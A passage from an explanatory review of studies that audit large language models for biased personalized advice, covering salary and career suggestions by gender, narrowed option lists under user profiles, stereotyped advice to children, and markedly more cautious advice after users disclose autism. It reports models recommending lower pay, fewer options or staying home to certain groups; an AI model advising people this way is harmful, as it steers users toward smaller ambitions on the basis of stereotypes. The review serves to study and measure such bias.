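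An odds ratio also measures how much a term's position shifts between user groups, but not the position itself. A model could rank salary above parental leave for everyone and still produce these figures.

Some of the changes scale ambitions down more clearly than others. Part-time work nearly always means less pay, and often slower promotion. Relocation assistance matters mostly to people who are willing to move for a better job, and client work builds a reputation and a network. Recommending part-time work to women, and relocation assistance and client work to men, is therefore closer to recommending different careers than different perks.

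### Breadwinners and caregivers

Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults to rate each of the 25 terms on a scale from −10 (strongly associated with the traditional role of breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the traditional role of caregiver). This avoided the circularity of labelling terms as feminine or masculine after seeing the results. They then compared the ratings with how much more important the models had ranked each term for men than for women.

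The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favour it for men (Spearman's correlation −0.71, 95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). Spearman's coefficient compares the order of items on two lists, where 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The interval is wide because the comparison has only 25 points, one for each term, however many thousands of answers they summarise. The pattern appeared in all four models.

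The ratings make it unlikely that the differences are random quirks of four models, since the quirks would have to match a division of labour that ordinary Americans recognize. They don't show what caused the pattern. It could come from the models' training text, later training on human feedback, system prompts or the way a model samples its words, and an audit of finished models can't separate these causes. Born and colleagues suspect that models favour whatever a typical person in the user's gender role would approve of, but say their study design can't confirm this.

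They also describe many of the effects on individual terms as modest. The concern is that a slight push in the same direction, repeated across millions of conversations, could change what women as a group ask for. That is plausible, but they did not observe anyone following the advice. The jobs, the language and the raters were also all American. A model might rank parental leave differently in a country where the law guarantees a year of it, since there is less to negotiate.

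### How to measure what an answer leaves out

The ranking task can't detect omissions, and counting mentions can't show whether an omitted option would have helped the user. For example, someone who will never have children loses nothing when a model leaves out parental leave. To measure option narrowing properly, a researcher needs to know which options would be useful to each user.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a standard and tested 13 models against it. They described each persona by ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. Some personas came from real Reddit posts and others were synthetic. Each model answered advice questions under four conditions: with no information about the user,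 with the profile, with excerpts from simulated earlier conversations (a stand-in for memory), and with both the profile and the excerpts. The conversations touched on the question's subject but never contained the answer.

To find out what a model could have suggested, the researchers paired 50 personas with 100 open-ended questions and collected all the answers. Software merged near-duplicates, such as "photography" and "freelance photography", leaving about 20 options for a typical question. GPT-5.1 then marked which of these would be useful to each persona. The researchers instructed it to reject only options that were clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant. For instance, becoming a research scientist would fail for someone who had dropped out of high school, but consulting would pass for someone with a physical illness. Six human annotators checked a sample of these judgments and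 agreed with 84% of them on average, with individual rates ranging from 71% to 97%.

The score is the fraction of the useful options that the model's answer includes. If *A* is the set of options useful to this user and *C* is the set of options in the answer, then

useful-item recall = |*C* ∩ *A*| ÷ |*A*|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set and *C* ∩ *A* is the set of options that are in both.

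In one example from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a user profile. The pool for the question held 39 options, 16 of them useful to the persona. The model's answer included 12 options from the pool, of which seven were useful to the persona and five were not. It missed the other nine useful options, so recall was 7 ÷ 16, or 44%. Without any information about the user, the same model had offered 19 options.

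### How much the models left out

Recall fell for every one of the 13 models when they had a profile. These are the figures for eight of them:

| Model | No user information | Profile | Memory | Profile and memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
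| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 40.6% | 44.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

The 13 models kept an average of 81.3% of the useful options without user information and 43.5% with a profile. Stronger models did not always do better with a profile, as GPT-5.4 kept fewer options than GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Memory of old conversations barely lowered the share for GPT-5.4-mini but lowered it by nearly 40 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the user had not stated a profile and those conversations did not answer the question.

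The size of these falls is less certain than the table suggests, because other analyses in the same paper produced different numbers. In a regression on 200 pairs of personas and questions, adding a profile lowered recall by 0.055. If recall is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is a loss of 5.5 percentage points, far less than the 38 points in the main results. In a separate check of how many past conversations to retrieve, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 61% to 66% with both profile and memory, about twice its figure in the table. Wang and colleagues don't reconcile these results. It seems safe to say that giving these models a profile made them leave out useful options, but not that the profile typically removed half of them.

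### The question about side income

An average fall in recall would be a roughly equal problem for everyone. Leaving out different options for different groups would be more relevant to adaptive preferences, especially if the model left out better-paid options for people who already had less. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in answers to one question, about common kinds of side income.

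In the test, personas aged 22 or under tended to get entry-level online work, such as surveys, small paid tasks and virtual assistance, and lost professional and high-growth options. Female personas were more likely to get suggestions such as selling crafts or freelance photography, and less likely to get higher-tier career options. Personas in poor physical health lost better-paid suggestions such as consulting, which a person can often do sitting at home.

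If these patterns are general, they matter more than most of the salary gaps, because a woman who never hears of consulting may not consider it, while one who asks for $5,000 too little has still applied for the job. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a single question and about 20 personas, and the paper does not name the model that answered. If half of the personas were women, changing the answer given to one of them would change the share of women who got a given suggestion by about ten percentage points.

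The researchers also tested each of 42 possible suggestions against each attribute at the 5% threshold. Chance alone could produce about two significant results per attribute, and the paper mentions no correction for this.

A more basic problem is that the personas differed in ten ways at once. One is a 25-year-old woman who teaches physical education, has injured knee ligaments, is poor and is depressed. If a model doesn't suggest consulting to someone like her, the reason could be her gender, but it could equally be her age, job, income or health. Comparing women with men in a group this small and varied can't show that gender caused the exclusion, although Wang and colleagues describe their measure as showing that an attribute causes an exclusion. An audit that changed only the persona's gender could show whether gender was the cause.

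### When a shorter list is a better one

Good advisers also leave things out. A careers counsellor who listed 39 kinds of side income for every client would not be doing the job well. So a fall in recall does not by itself show harm.

Wang and colleagues' measure already allows for part of this, since leaving out an option that is useless to the persona does not lower the score. But the bar for "useful" was low. For one persona, 34 of 39 options passed, so the model's answer, which contained 12 options, could not have scored above 35% even if all 12 were useful. Recall falls when an answer is short as well as when it is biased, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

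The paper describes five personas in enough detail to check whether the shorter answers were at least better chosen. All five had asked Gemini 2.5 Flash the same question. Of the 55 options in their combined answers, 44 (80%) were useful to the persona who received them, compared with 67% of the options in the pools they came from. The profile may therefore have helped the model pick somewhat more useful options, but the answers also left out about two-thirds of the useful options in the pools. Five cases are far too few for a conclusion, but they suggest that personalization improves the selection and omits useful options at the same time, so it is unhelpful to ask whether it is good or bad as a whole.

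Annotators did not seem to mind the loss. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of answers to these advice questions at an average of 4.6 without user information, 4.5 with a profile, and 4.3 with a profile and memory. The shorter answers may have been about as good. But a person who sees only the short answer can't tell what it leaves out, so these ratings are weak evidence on whether narrowing does harm.

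It may be more useful to look at why an option disappeared. In two examples of severe narrowing from Wang and colleagues, a teenage musician got 13% as many options as someone with no profile, and the owner of a martial-arts studio got 20%. The examples come from questions about work stress and side income, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which question produced which figure. For side income, a short list built around the owner's studio and paying students could be excellent advice, and the teenager may be too young for some kinds of work. In such cases, the profile contains a fact that affects what the person can do. Being a woman does not affect whether someone can work as a consultant, so omitting that option because of gender alone would not make the advice fit her better. Illness falls in between because it rules out some kinds of work but not others, and a model that doesn't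 know which should probably ask.

The question in this study asked what the common kinds of side income are. That is a request for an overview, and the common kinds are the same whoever is asking, whereas "What should I do to earn extra money?" invites the adviser to choose. Someone who wants an overview and gets a selection will probably assume the selection is complete. Narrowing also seems hard to prevent, since models recovered only a small part of the loss when the researchers told them to consider first whether they needed the profile.

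### Career suggestions to girls and boys

The order of goals and the missing options are both more serious problems when the user is a child. The managers in the salary audits have already chosen a career and presumably know roughly what it offers. A ten-year-old who asks what she could become has few settled wishes, and the answer may influence which ones she forms.

Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a child's first name and age and asked it to list ten things the child could become. They used the ten most popular girls' names and the ten most popular boys' names for each age group, and made the request eight times for each name, each time in a new chat. They did this in English and Danish for ages 10 and 15, in Catalan for ages 12 and 16, and in Hindi for age 16, which produced 1,120 lists.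 They counted the suggestions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

Boys got significantly more STEM suggestions than girls in all four languages. Due and colleagues put the difference at 10% in most cases, which appears to mean about one extra suggestion in a list of ten. In a small pilot in English, lists for "John" averaged 3.6 STEM careers and lists for "Anna" averaged 2.4. In an extreme example, a list for a 15-year-old Aiden was nearly all technical, with software, robotics, data science and aerospace engineering, while one for Isabella offered writing, activism, teaching and social work along with "scientist". In Catalan, the gap between girls and boys was wider at 16 than at 12.

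Some of the more interesting differences don't show up in the count of STEM careers. English-speaking ten-year-olds of both sexes got about the same number of suggestions for specialist doctors, but "pediatrician" made up 13 of the 24 suggestions for girls and three of the 25.5 for boys (the researchers counted mixed suggestions as halves). In Hindi, girls got "teacher" much more often, and boys got more suggestions in finance. Checking only whether girls get suggestions in medicine or education would miss these differences within fields.

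Not all the results point to smaller ambitions for girls. ChatGPT suggested becoming an astronaut in all 160 English lists for ten-year-olds. Girls got more suggestions in law than boys did, and in Hindi they also got more suggestions to become a doctor. Becoming a lawyer is hardly less ambitious than becoming an engineer. The study clearly shows that GPT-3.5 suggested different careers depending on the gender of a name, but whether the girls' lists were less ambitious depends on how one ranks the careers.

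While designing the test, Due and colleagues also noticed that naming mathematics as a favourite subject produced ten suggestions in mathematics. They dropped such details, which made the lists hard to compare, and so did not test whether a girl and a boy who both liked mathematics would get the same list. This would be worth knowing because, if a stated interest removes the gap, the children most exposed to stereotyped suggestions are those who don't yet know what they like.

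GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its results are mainly of historical interest. The children's rights organization Plan International published a report on a more recent test, *Same question, different answers*, in October 2026. According to the report's Finnish press release, *Uusi selvitys* (2026), researchers in Britain tested ChatGPT 5.3 before May 2026 on questions about mental health, body image, safety and careers. They wrote as teenagers of different genders, ages and ethnic backgrounds, with and without disabilities. They ran each request three times, using a private browser window so that earlier chats could not affect the answers.

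ChatGPT typically suggested nursing, childcare and mental health work to girls, and more often suggested that boys become doctors, paramedics or firefighters. In an example from Infobae's *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026), two 15-year-olds both said they wanted a job helping others. ChatGPT suggested the emergency services to the boy and childcare and mental health work to the girl.

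Both teenagers had stated the same goal, so a difference in what they wanted can't explain why the model suggested different jobs. A firefighter's job is not obviously better than a mental health worker's, but a doctor's more clearly ranks above a nurse's in pay, training and authority. Childcare is also badly paid in many countries, so a girl who follows the suggestion may give up income without realizing it.

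Plan's researchers also asked ChatGPT about salaries. In one test, it advised a 19-year-old woman to ask for £26,000 and a man with an otherwise identical profile to ask for £28,000, describing her figure as a reasonable base and his as an assertive one. Infobae reports that when the profile included a disability, ChatGPT told the young man in one run that it should not affect his pay, and suggested more than it had for a man without a disability. It gave young women with disabilities no such reassurance, and in two of three runs it advised them to ask for less than a woman without a disability.

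Three runs are too few to establish that contrast, which would be among the most troubling findings on this subject because the model would be correcting for discrimination in one case and passing it on in the other. If an unbiased model picked one of three salary figures at random each time, a woman with a disability would get a lower figure than a woman without one in at least two of three comparisons about a quarter of the time. A report covering many topics and many kinds of teenager will contain several such patterns by chance. The career suggestions are more credible than the salary figures, since similar ones recurred across the tests and they resemble what Due and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

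News coverage has also made some of the results unclear. El Español's *Así perpetúa la IA los sesgos en los más jóvenes* (2026) reports that Black women got markedly lower salary figures than Black men, whereas Infobae describes the advice to Black women as less firmly worded, which does not necessarily mean the figures were lower.

Plan also surveyed 99 people aged 13 to 19 on four continents. According to El Español, 59% of the boys and 52% of the girls thought that AI treats everyone the same. The sample is small, so it is weak evidence about teenagers in general. The belief is understandable, though, since a girl who asks ChatGPT about careers doesn't see the list her brother would get.

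## Advice after a user discloses autism, tested by audit and interview

People who tell a chatbot "I am autistic" usually expect this to change the answer, because they hope to get advice that fits them better, whereas someone who signs a message "Claire" doesn't expect the name to matter. To show that a difference in advice after disclosure is bias, an auditor therefore needs to know how the advice differs and whether the people affected want that difference. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) examined both questions by auditing six models and then showing some of the results to 11 autistic adults. Petrova (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, quotes Wohn, who is autistic, on how tempting it would have been, growing up, to ask for advice from something that seemed objective.

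### Testing for a stereotype

The researchers began the six-step audit by collecting 12 stereotypes of autistic people from earlier studies, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options. To test for introversion, they had a tired user ask whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. Six models then each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype and made the results less dependent on the researchers' wording.

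In the fourth step, the researchers added a direct statement of the trait or its opposite, such as "introverted" or "extroverted", and checked that this changed the advice. In the fifth step, they compared requests that disclosed autism with requests that didn't. Finally, they compared the two effects scenario by scenario. If a model treats autistic users as introverts, disclosing autism should change the advice most in the scenarios where stating introversion does.

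The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3. Each answered every scenario ten times in each of the four conditions, giving about 345,000 answers in total.

Most audits have no validation step, so readers must trust that a given answer reflects a given stereotype. With validation, researchers can also learn something when disclosure has no effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended giving up on a hard problem in 85% of its answers to users who called themselves unintelligent (or a synonym) and 37% of its answers to those who called themselves intelligent. The figure was 57% whether or not users disclosed autism. Answers to these scenarios clearly depended on how intelligent users said they were, so Claude apparently didn't assume that users who disclosed autism were less intelligent.

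The test for the stereotype that autistic people are mean was less useful. Stating that trait changed the advice significantly in only two of the six models, so it means little that disclosing autism rarely changed it either. Across all 72 combinations of model and stereotype, stating the trait changed the advice significantly in 64, and disclosing autism did so in 36.

### A date or an evening at home

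In the romance dilemma, friends have set the user up on a date, and the user is anxious and unsure about going. Llama 4 Scout recommended staying home in 590 of 1,200 answers (49%) when the request didn't mention autism, and in 832 (69%) when it did.

Wohn and colleagues report such changes as a relative gap. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of answers that recommend an option with and without the disclosure, then

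gap = |*P*₁ − *P*₂| ÷ max(*P*₁, *P*₂)

Llama's gap for dating was 0.40, because the share of answers in favour of the date fell from 51% to 31%. Counting the recommendations to stay home instead gives a gap of only 0.29 for the same answers, so the plain percentages are easier to interpret.

In the validation step, Llama recommended staying home in 67% of its answers to users who described themselves with words such as "unattractive", "unromantic" or "loner", and in 49% of its answers to users who chose words such as "attractive" or "romantic". Disclosing autism changed the advice about as much as replacing the flattering words with the unflattering ones.

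The scenarios in which the trait words had the most effect were not reliably the ones in which autism did, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that Llama's advice reflected an assumption that autistic people don't want romance. Wohn and colleagues think the advice followed another rule of thumb, possibly a general aversion to risk. The choice of trait words may also have weakened the match, because a person who is asexual and a person who feels ugly have quite different reasons to skip a date.

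### Where the advice became more cautious

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in at least five of the six models for four stereotypes: introverted, obsessive, aromantic and dangerous. The table shows the share of answers that recommended the more cautious option, without and then with the disclosure, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Decline a social invitation | Choose a favourite over something new | Stay home instead of going on a date | Let an offence go instead of confronting someone |
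| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |
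| Average | 35% → 74% | 42% → 82% | 34% → 46% | 36% → 43% |

The changes for invitations and new experiences were far larger than most of the gender gaps in salary advice. The change for invitations matters more, because someone who regularly turns them down may end up with fewer friends, while the original dilemma about new experiences was only about which film to suggest to friends. The changes for dating and confrontation were smaller, and each was statistically significant in all but one model (Gemini for dating and GPT-4o-mini for confrontation).

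The "dangerous" label is probably misleading. Llama and DeepSeek were more likely to recommend confrontation to users who called themselves dangerous or violent, but less likely to recommend it to autistic users. The models evidently didn't treat autistic users as a threat, and may instead have stereotyped them as people who cope badly with conflict.

Disclosing autism had almost no effect on the advice in scenarios testing stereotypes about intelligence, honesty and meanness. In scenarios about being weird, difficult, unemotional, creative or socially unskilled, it had significant effects in at most three models. One of these effects made the advice bolder. When users disclosed autism, GPT-4o-mini told them to push for their own unusual idea in a group project in 82% of answers, compared with 70% when they didn't.

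Because of the study's design, the results may not fully apply to ordinary conversations. The models had to choose one of two options, while a chatbot could normally suggest going for one drink and leaving early. The request also introduced autism with the words "I have the following attribute", which is close to an instruction to take it into account. The researchers didn't test any other diagnosis, so the caution may not be specific to autism. All six models came out between mid-2024 and spring 2025.

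### What autistic adults thought of the advice

The 11 interviewees lived in the United States, were 22 to 65 years old and had a formal autism diagnosis. Some never used chatbots, and others used them several times a day. Each looked at three charts of audit results, with a model's explanation of one of its choices. They then looked at three pairs of free-form answers, with one answer in each pair written after the user disclosed autism and the other written without that disclosure.

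Some participants found the cautious advice restrictive or infantilizing. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real harm. Another described the advice as "keeping you safe" but "not helping you be you". Others valued the caution. One didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", and another thought the advice might give them more confidence in their own judgment. The same participant could also find the advice helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another. Wohn and colleagues call this tension the safety-opportunity paradox.

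A request for advice can leave out the facts that matter most. Suppose two autistic colleagues, Dana and Sam, are tired after work and ask a model whether to join the others for drinks. The model tells both that they can go home. Dana is relieved, because she knows a loud bar would leave her unable to work the next day. Sam has wanted friends at work for a year but goes home every time, and now has one more reason to do so. The diagnosis reflects a real limit for Dana, but in Sam's case the model has replaced a personal wish with an assumption about autistic people in general.

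Wohn and colleagues cite research in which autistic people were about as interested in romantic relationships as other people but had fewer opportunities to form them. An autistic person who stopped wanting a partner because finding one seemed hopeless may have an adaptive preference in roughly Elster's sense, but someone who never wanted a partner does not. Advice to stay home could suit the person who never wanted a partner but reinforce the resignation of the one who gave up. The diagnosis alone doesn't show which of them a model is advising.

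The participants' opinions also depended on how the advice was presented. Many assumed from the charts that the models were biased or condescending, then softened when they read an explanation that mentioned the user's comfort. Ordinary users see the explanations but not the charts. The explanations may have shown that the advice was more considerate than it had looked, or they may just have been persuasive.

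Eleven interviews can show that both reactions exist and why people have them, but not how common each reaction is. Even a random sample of 11 would miss a view held by one autistic adult in 20 more than half the time, and this sample came from mailing lists and online forums. The participants also judged advice about other people's dilemmas, in examples the researchers had picked. None of them had followed the advice, so the interviews can't show whether it would have left them better rested or lonelier. The sample also included no teenagers, who may have less experience to weigh against a chatbot's answer.

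Despite their criticisms, most participants would disclose their autism when asking for advice about relationships with other people, and only one would not. Several preferred to describe specific traits or needs instead of giving the diagnosis.

### Disclosing a need instead of a diagnosis

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled American adults, who mostly turned their disabilities into practical instructions. A wheelchair user, for example, might ask for wheelchair-accessible date ideas. Such a request specifies the limit that matters and makes clear that the user intends to go. The participants generally mentioned a diagnosis only for medical questions or when they expected the label to give the assistant useful information. Users may therefore say "I am autistic" on its own less often than the audit implies.

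A chatbot's memory can undo this care by carrying information about a disability into unrelated conversations. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of the stored memories of 80 ChatGPT users. In that analysis, 35% of the users had health-related information saved, and ChatGPT had created 96% of all the entries without being asked.

### Poverty, caste and hardship

Few audits test how a disclosed disadvantage affects advice about goals. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does so for university applications. In its prompts, invented students from 40 countries stated their gender, nationality and financial background, then asked three small open models for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance. The researchers scored each university from 0 to 1 by its place in the QS world rankings. Mistral 7B's recommendations averaged 0.96 for "high-class"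 students and 0.57 for "low-class" ones, equivalent to a drop from about 44th place to 513th. The drop was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (0.90 to 0.79) and Gemma 7B (0.65 to 0.55).

Shailya and colleagues call this digital gatekeeping, because scholarships can make a leading university affordable for a poor student. Recommending a cheaper university might still be sensible for someone who can't risk debt. But the students had asked where they were likely to be accepted, and a lack of money is weak evidence about their grades. A better answer would have included some leading universities and the scholarships they offer.

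Mahajan (2026) found a similar effect of caste on financial forecasts in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*. GPT-4o advised invented Indian users and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after the advice. On average, its estimates after the advice were 38% lower for users from Scheduled Castes, the groups once treated as untouchable, than for users in the "General" category. Most of this difference came from its estimates before the advice, which were already 46% lower. The estimated gain from the advice was 19% smaller. A low forecast can discourage someone from investing, but here it mainly reflects an assumption about present wealth, which users could correct by stating what they have.

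Models can also give people in hardship sympathy instead of useful advice. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on requests such as one from a frightened user who has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. Raters mentally deleted the comforting sentences and judged whether a useful answer remained. In scenarios with a practical obstacle, comfort had replaced help in 0% to 37.7% of answers, depending on the model, and more capable models generally did better. The study did not vary the user's identity, so it can't show whether disabled or poor users get more comfort and less help than others with the same problem.

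None of these studies compared the models with human advisers, who might be just as cautious. According to Qazinform's *AI chatbots may reinforce stigma around mental illness and HIV, study warns*, researchers in a related experiment had both models and people complete 51 stories about characters with and without health conditions, in which a character might be invited out or chosen for a project at work. The models were 13 to 17 times more likely to produce a bad outcome for a character with a health condition than for one without, and the people were up to 23 times more likely. Completing a story is not the same as giving advice, but the result suggests that an autistic user would not necessarily get bolder advice from an acquaintance than from a chatbot.

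## Studies in which the model must infer who the user is

Wohn and colleagues told the models that the user was autistic, but most users leave a model to infer who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in more than 34,000 real conversations very rarely stated their demographic characteristics. An audit that puts "I am a Black woman" into every request therefore simulates an unusual user.

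Stating a user's demographics might hide a model's bias or exaggerate it. Companies train models to treat people fairly, and a stated label may trigger that behaviour if it resembles the training examples. But a model may also treat the label as a request to tailor the answer, since people don't usually mention irrelevant facts about themselves.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) tested 14 models for hidden bias using 100 everyday moral dilemmas. The prompts either labelled the person in the dilemma ("woman, Hispanic") or made the model work out the same facts from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, models were 4.4 percentage points more likely to abandon a decision that benefited the person, and only 0.9 points more likely to switch to one that did. The result held when the models solved the puzzle correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted modestly, and GPT-4o shifted in the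 person's favour.

This is only indirect evidence about advice, because the dilemmas concerned third parties and users don't reveal who they are through logic puzzles. The average shift went against men and White people as well as women and minorities, so solving a puzzle first may make models slightly harsher towards everyone.

### Real conversations as a cue

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, let the model infer the user's identity from how the user wrote. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people chatted with various language models and reported their age, gender, ethnicity and background. They added a new question to the end of each conversation, as though the same user had asked it, and gave the whole text to Llama 3 70B or Qwen3 32B. The new question was the same for everyone, so any difference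 between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

The questions covered salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts. Each salary question described the job, the employer, the city and the user's education and experience, then asked what starting salary to request. The model had to reply with a single number.

The models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White and mixed-ethnicity users than to White users, which matches the direction that Sorokovikova and colleagues found when users stated their ethnicity. The gaps were small, with the largest averaging just over $400, or about half a percent of an $80,000 salary. The models also recommended lower salaries to older users. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and Qwen3 recommended higher salaries to non-binary users than to men.

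Other kinds of advice often favoured different groups, so the salary result is not part of a general tendency to give White men the better answer. Both models tended to recommend medical attention more often to non-White users than to White users with the same symptoms, although they recommended it less often to mixed-ethnicity users. In legal advice, Qwen3 gave more advantageous answers to Black users than to White users, and Llama 3 gave more advantageous answers to women than to men. The two models' legal biases tended to run in opposite directions. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits.

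Kearney and colleagues also report that some groups got significantly different answers from the reference group on more than half of the questions in an application. But for the medical and legal questions, they chose the versions on which each model was least certain. They also measured the probability of a "yes", which can shift without changing the answer a user would see. Users would probably see different answers on a much smaller share of ordinary questions.

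The researchers also could not separate ethnicity from region, because nearly all the Black participants in PRISM came from Africa and nearly all the African participants were Black. They therefore adjusted the ethnicity comparison for age, gender and type of conversation, but not for region. A lower salary for "Black users" in this study may reflect how the model treats people who write like Nigerians or Kenyans, and it may not apply to Black Americans.

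### The topic of the earlier conversation

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated this experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used PRISM and a second dataset of 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States. Where salary gaps were statistically significant, the difference between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. But swapping one conversation for another could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

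The topic of the earlier conversation was usually the best predictor of the recommendation. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary figures, while users who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. The researchers then compared pairs of users to separate the effect of topic from that of demographic group. When two users had discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary figures for them differed by an average of $1,483 if they belonged to the same group and $1,508 if they didn't. When they had discussed different topics, the averages were $1,677 and $1,681. A difference in topic therefore added $173 to $194 to the average gap, while a difference in group added at most $25.

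Younger people in PRISM talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary figures. But topics account for only some of the group differences, since including them in the analysis reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 15%. The age result is also the reverse of what Kearney and colleagues found with other models and many of the same conversations, so even real conversations don't consistently show which age group is disadvantaged.

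For adaptive preferences, the effect of budget talk may matter more than the gender gaps. Someone who asks how to make groceries last until payday, and then what salary to request, could get a lower target because they revealed they were short of money. The model could carry that constraint into its advice without any information about the person's gender or ethnicity. It is less certain that this happens in normal use, because the researchers added the salary questions to conversations that had not naturally led to them.

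The models probably weren't recognizing users' identities and then applying a stereotype. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven user characteristics from the PRISM conversations, it did better on only two, gender and English proficiency, than it would have by always guessing the most common answer.

### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether researchers can treat different cues as substitutes for one another. They expanded Kearney and colleagues' salary, health and legal questions into 14.8 million prompts and gave them to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They compared Black with White users and women with men, using four cues:

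- a first name, which the prompt presented as an entry in the chatbot's memory
- an explicit label in the same format, such as "User is a Black male"
- a real earlier conversation with a person from the group
- for race only, a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated these changes between pairs of cues across questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that both cues moved the answers in the same pattern.

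Three different lists of names had almost identical effects, with correlations of about 0.99 even though the lists shared few names. The effects of names and explicit labels also correlated fairly well (0.84). The effects of earlier conversations correlated less with those of the other cues (about 0.7), and those of dialect correlated least (0.49). How the researchers conveyed a user's race affected the answers more than which race it was. With the same cue, the changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98, while two different cues for the same race produced changes that correlated at only 0.66.

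In salary advice, for example, the choice of cue can affect an audit's conclusion. The table gives the range of gaps each model produced across the cues.

| Model | Black users' salary relative to White users' | Women's salary relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% lower to 1.8% higher | 0.1% lower to 0.7% higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% lower to 1.5% higher | 2.4% lower to 0.7% higher |
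| OLMo 2 7B | 8.0% lower to 0.6% higher | 2.4% lower to 0.4% higher |

Suppose OLMo tells a White user to ask for $90,000. It would tell a Black user to ask for about $82,800 if the question were in dialect, and about $90,540 under the cue most favourable to Black users. An auditor who tested only one cue would report either serious discrimination or slight favouritism, depending on which of these two they chose.

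Tonneau and colleagues count a reversal in all six of these salary comparisons. That is a little generous, because they require only that two cues give results on opposite sides of equality, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. GPT-5.2's lowest figure for Black users was $90 below equality on a $90,000 salary, so its result is closer to no difference under one cue and a small advantage under another. Across all three tasks, a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. These figures also include disagreements about whether any difference existed.

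The cues have different effects partly because models recognize some more reliably than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99.3% of Black users from an explicit label, 8.6% to 35.6% from a name (depending on the list), 9.7% from dialect and fewer than 1% from an earlier conversation. But OLMo never identified a Black user from dialect, and dialect still lowered its salary figures by 8%, so it must have been reacting to the wording itself.

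When the models guessed that a user was Black, they tended to recommend more money. The difference was $1,239 for GPT-5.2, $427 for Llama and $339 for OLMo, after adjustment for the question, the race the cue was meant to signal and the reading level of the text. This makes it less likely that the lower salaries in Kearney and colleagues' study came from models recognizing Black users and undervaluing them, although the two studies used different models.

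### Older workers under six cues

The clearest reversal in salary advice concerns age. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o-mini. They used 1,666 questions from four datasets, including Kearney and colleagues' questions, medical claims to check, personal disputes to judge and requests for political writing. The personas varied in age, gender or ethnicity, and the researchers conveyed each characteristic in six ways. They put a name or an explicit label in either the system prompt or the user's message, or they added an earlier conversation from either a real person or a language model playing one.

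The table shows the average differences in recommended salary. A positive number means that the group named first got more.

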